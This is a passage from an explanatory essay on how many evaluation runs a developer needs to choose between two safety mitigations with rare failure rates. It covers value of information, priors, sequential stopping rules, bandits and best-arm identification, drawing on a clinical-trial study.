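Suppose the developer thinks each failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.1%, independently of the other. The average gap between them is a third of that range, or 0.033 percentage points. A choice made without data is wrong half the time, so its expected regret is 0.017 points. Over 100 million uses, that is about 16,700 failures, which would cost $167,000. This is the expected value of perfect information, the most the developer should pay to learn both rates exactly.

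An evaluation provides imperfect information. The amount by which it is expected to reduce the developer's expected loss is called the expected value of sample information. The developer should choose n to maximize this value minus the cost of the runs. With exact Poisson probabilities, the best sample is about 17,000 runs per arm. These runs cost $17,000 and reduce the expected loss by about $146,000, from $167,000 to $21,000.

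The result depends on the prior, as the table shows for three ranges. In each case, every rate in the range is equally likely.

| Range for both failure rates | Value of perfect information | Best number of runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | $167,000 | 17,000 |
| 0 to 1% | $1.67 million | 21,000 |
| 0.045% to 0.055% | $17,000 | 0 |

Extending the range to 1% makes information ten times as valuable but hardly changes the sample size, because most of the added gaps are large enough to detect with few runs. In the last row, the rates differ so little that no affordable evaluation is likely to show which is lower. Each further pair of runs would cost $1 and gain at most $0.83, so the developer should choose a mitigation at random. Two developers who agree on every price can therefore disagree about whether to run the evaluation.

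Stakes also affect the sample less when the developer uses a prior. As the standard error shrinks, a wrong choice does less harm, and gaps small enough to cause one become less likely. Expected regret therefore falls roughly as 1/n, and the best sample size grows roughly as the square root of the stakes. With a billion uses, the prior in the first row leads to about 61,000 runs per arm, compared with 113,000 for the worst case.

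Alban and colleagues find the same square-root growth in large populations. They apply their method to ProFHER, a British trial that tested surgery against a sling in 250 patients with a broken shoulder. With a prior equivalent to data from only two pairs of patients and the trial's actual recruitment rate, their best designs had less than 32% power to detect the smallest difference considered relevant. Yet if the true difference was that size, the designs still gave at least an 87% chance of choosing the better treatment.

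Their model also accounts for delay. If a treatment will be used only until a fixed date, each month of the trial leaves one month less to benefit from the result, so the best trial is shorter. The same applies to a developer that expects to replace its model within a year, because a slow evaluation reduces U.

### Stopping early

So far the developer has fixed n in advance. A sequential design lets the developer check the results along the way and stop once they are clear enough.

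When failures are rare, the developer can run both mitigations equally often, stop when one has four more failures than the other, and choose the one with fewer. If one failure rate is twice the other, each failure in the difference doubles the odds that the mitigation with more failures is the worse one, so the chance of choosing the worse mitigation is 1/(1 + 2⁴), or about 6%. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes about 710 runs per mitigation on average. A fixed sample with the same error rate needs about 1,450.

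But the rule can waste many runs on mitigations that are almost equally good. If both fail once in 10,000 runs, a lead of four failures takes an average of 80,000 runs per arm to appear, and the choice between the mitigations makes no difference. The developer therefore also needs a maximum number of runs.

A developer who has prices and a prior can stop testing when further runs would cost more than they are worth. Suppose the prior covers failure rates from 0 to 0.1%, and after 10,000 runs per arm A has failed twice and B ten times. The expected loss from adopting A is then about $2,600, so even perfect information would be worth no more than that. Completing the planned 17,000 runs per arm would cost another $7,000, so the developer should adopt A. Alban and colleagues describe a sequential trial of this kind, in which investigators wait for the outcomes of patients already treated before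 choosing a treatment. A developer may likewise have to wait for people to grade the last answers.

Sequential designs need their own error calculations. If a developer runs an ordinary test at the 5% significance level after every batch and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises well above 5%.

Multi-armed bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, can also change how often they try each option. On Feit and Berman's website, one such algorithm, Thompson sampling, gained 136 more clicks than the best fixed test by gradually sending more visitors to the better page. An offline evaluation has no visitors to protect, so it can't gain in this way.

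Best-arm identification is closer to the developer's problem. These methods keep sampling until they can guarantee that the chosen option is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − η. (Most papers write δ for η, but here δ is the gap between the failure rates.) When there are many candidates, best-arm methods save runs by dropping clearly worse ones early.

In this guarantee, ε limits the loss from a single choice, apart from a small chance η of a larger loss, whereas in a regret calculation it limits the average loss over repeated evaluations. With a 1% cap on both failure rates, keeping average regret within 0.1 percentage points took 460 runs per arm. For the single-choice guarantee, a fixed sample needs about 51,000 runs per arm to ensure a 95% chance that the chosen mitigation is within 0.1 points of the better one. A sequential method can stop much sooner if the gap between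 the failure rates is large.

The stricter guarantee also keeps average regret within 0.1 points here. If the gap between the mitigations is smaller than that, a wrong choice loses less than 0.1 points. If the gap is larger, the developer chooses wrongly at most 5% of the time and loses at most one point each time, so average regret is at most 0.05 points. But keeping average regret within 0.1 points doesn't ensure the stricter guarantee, because it still allows a 20% chance of choosing a mitigation that is half a point worse.
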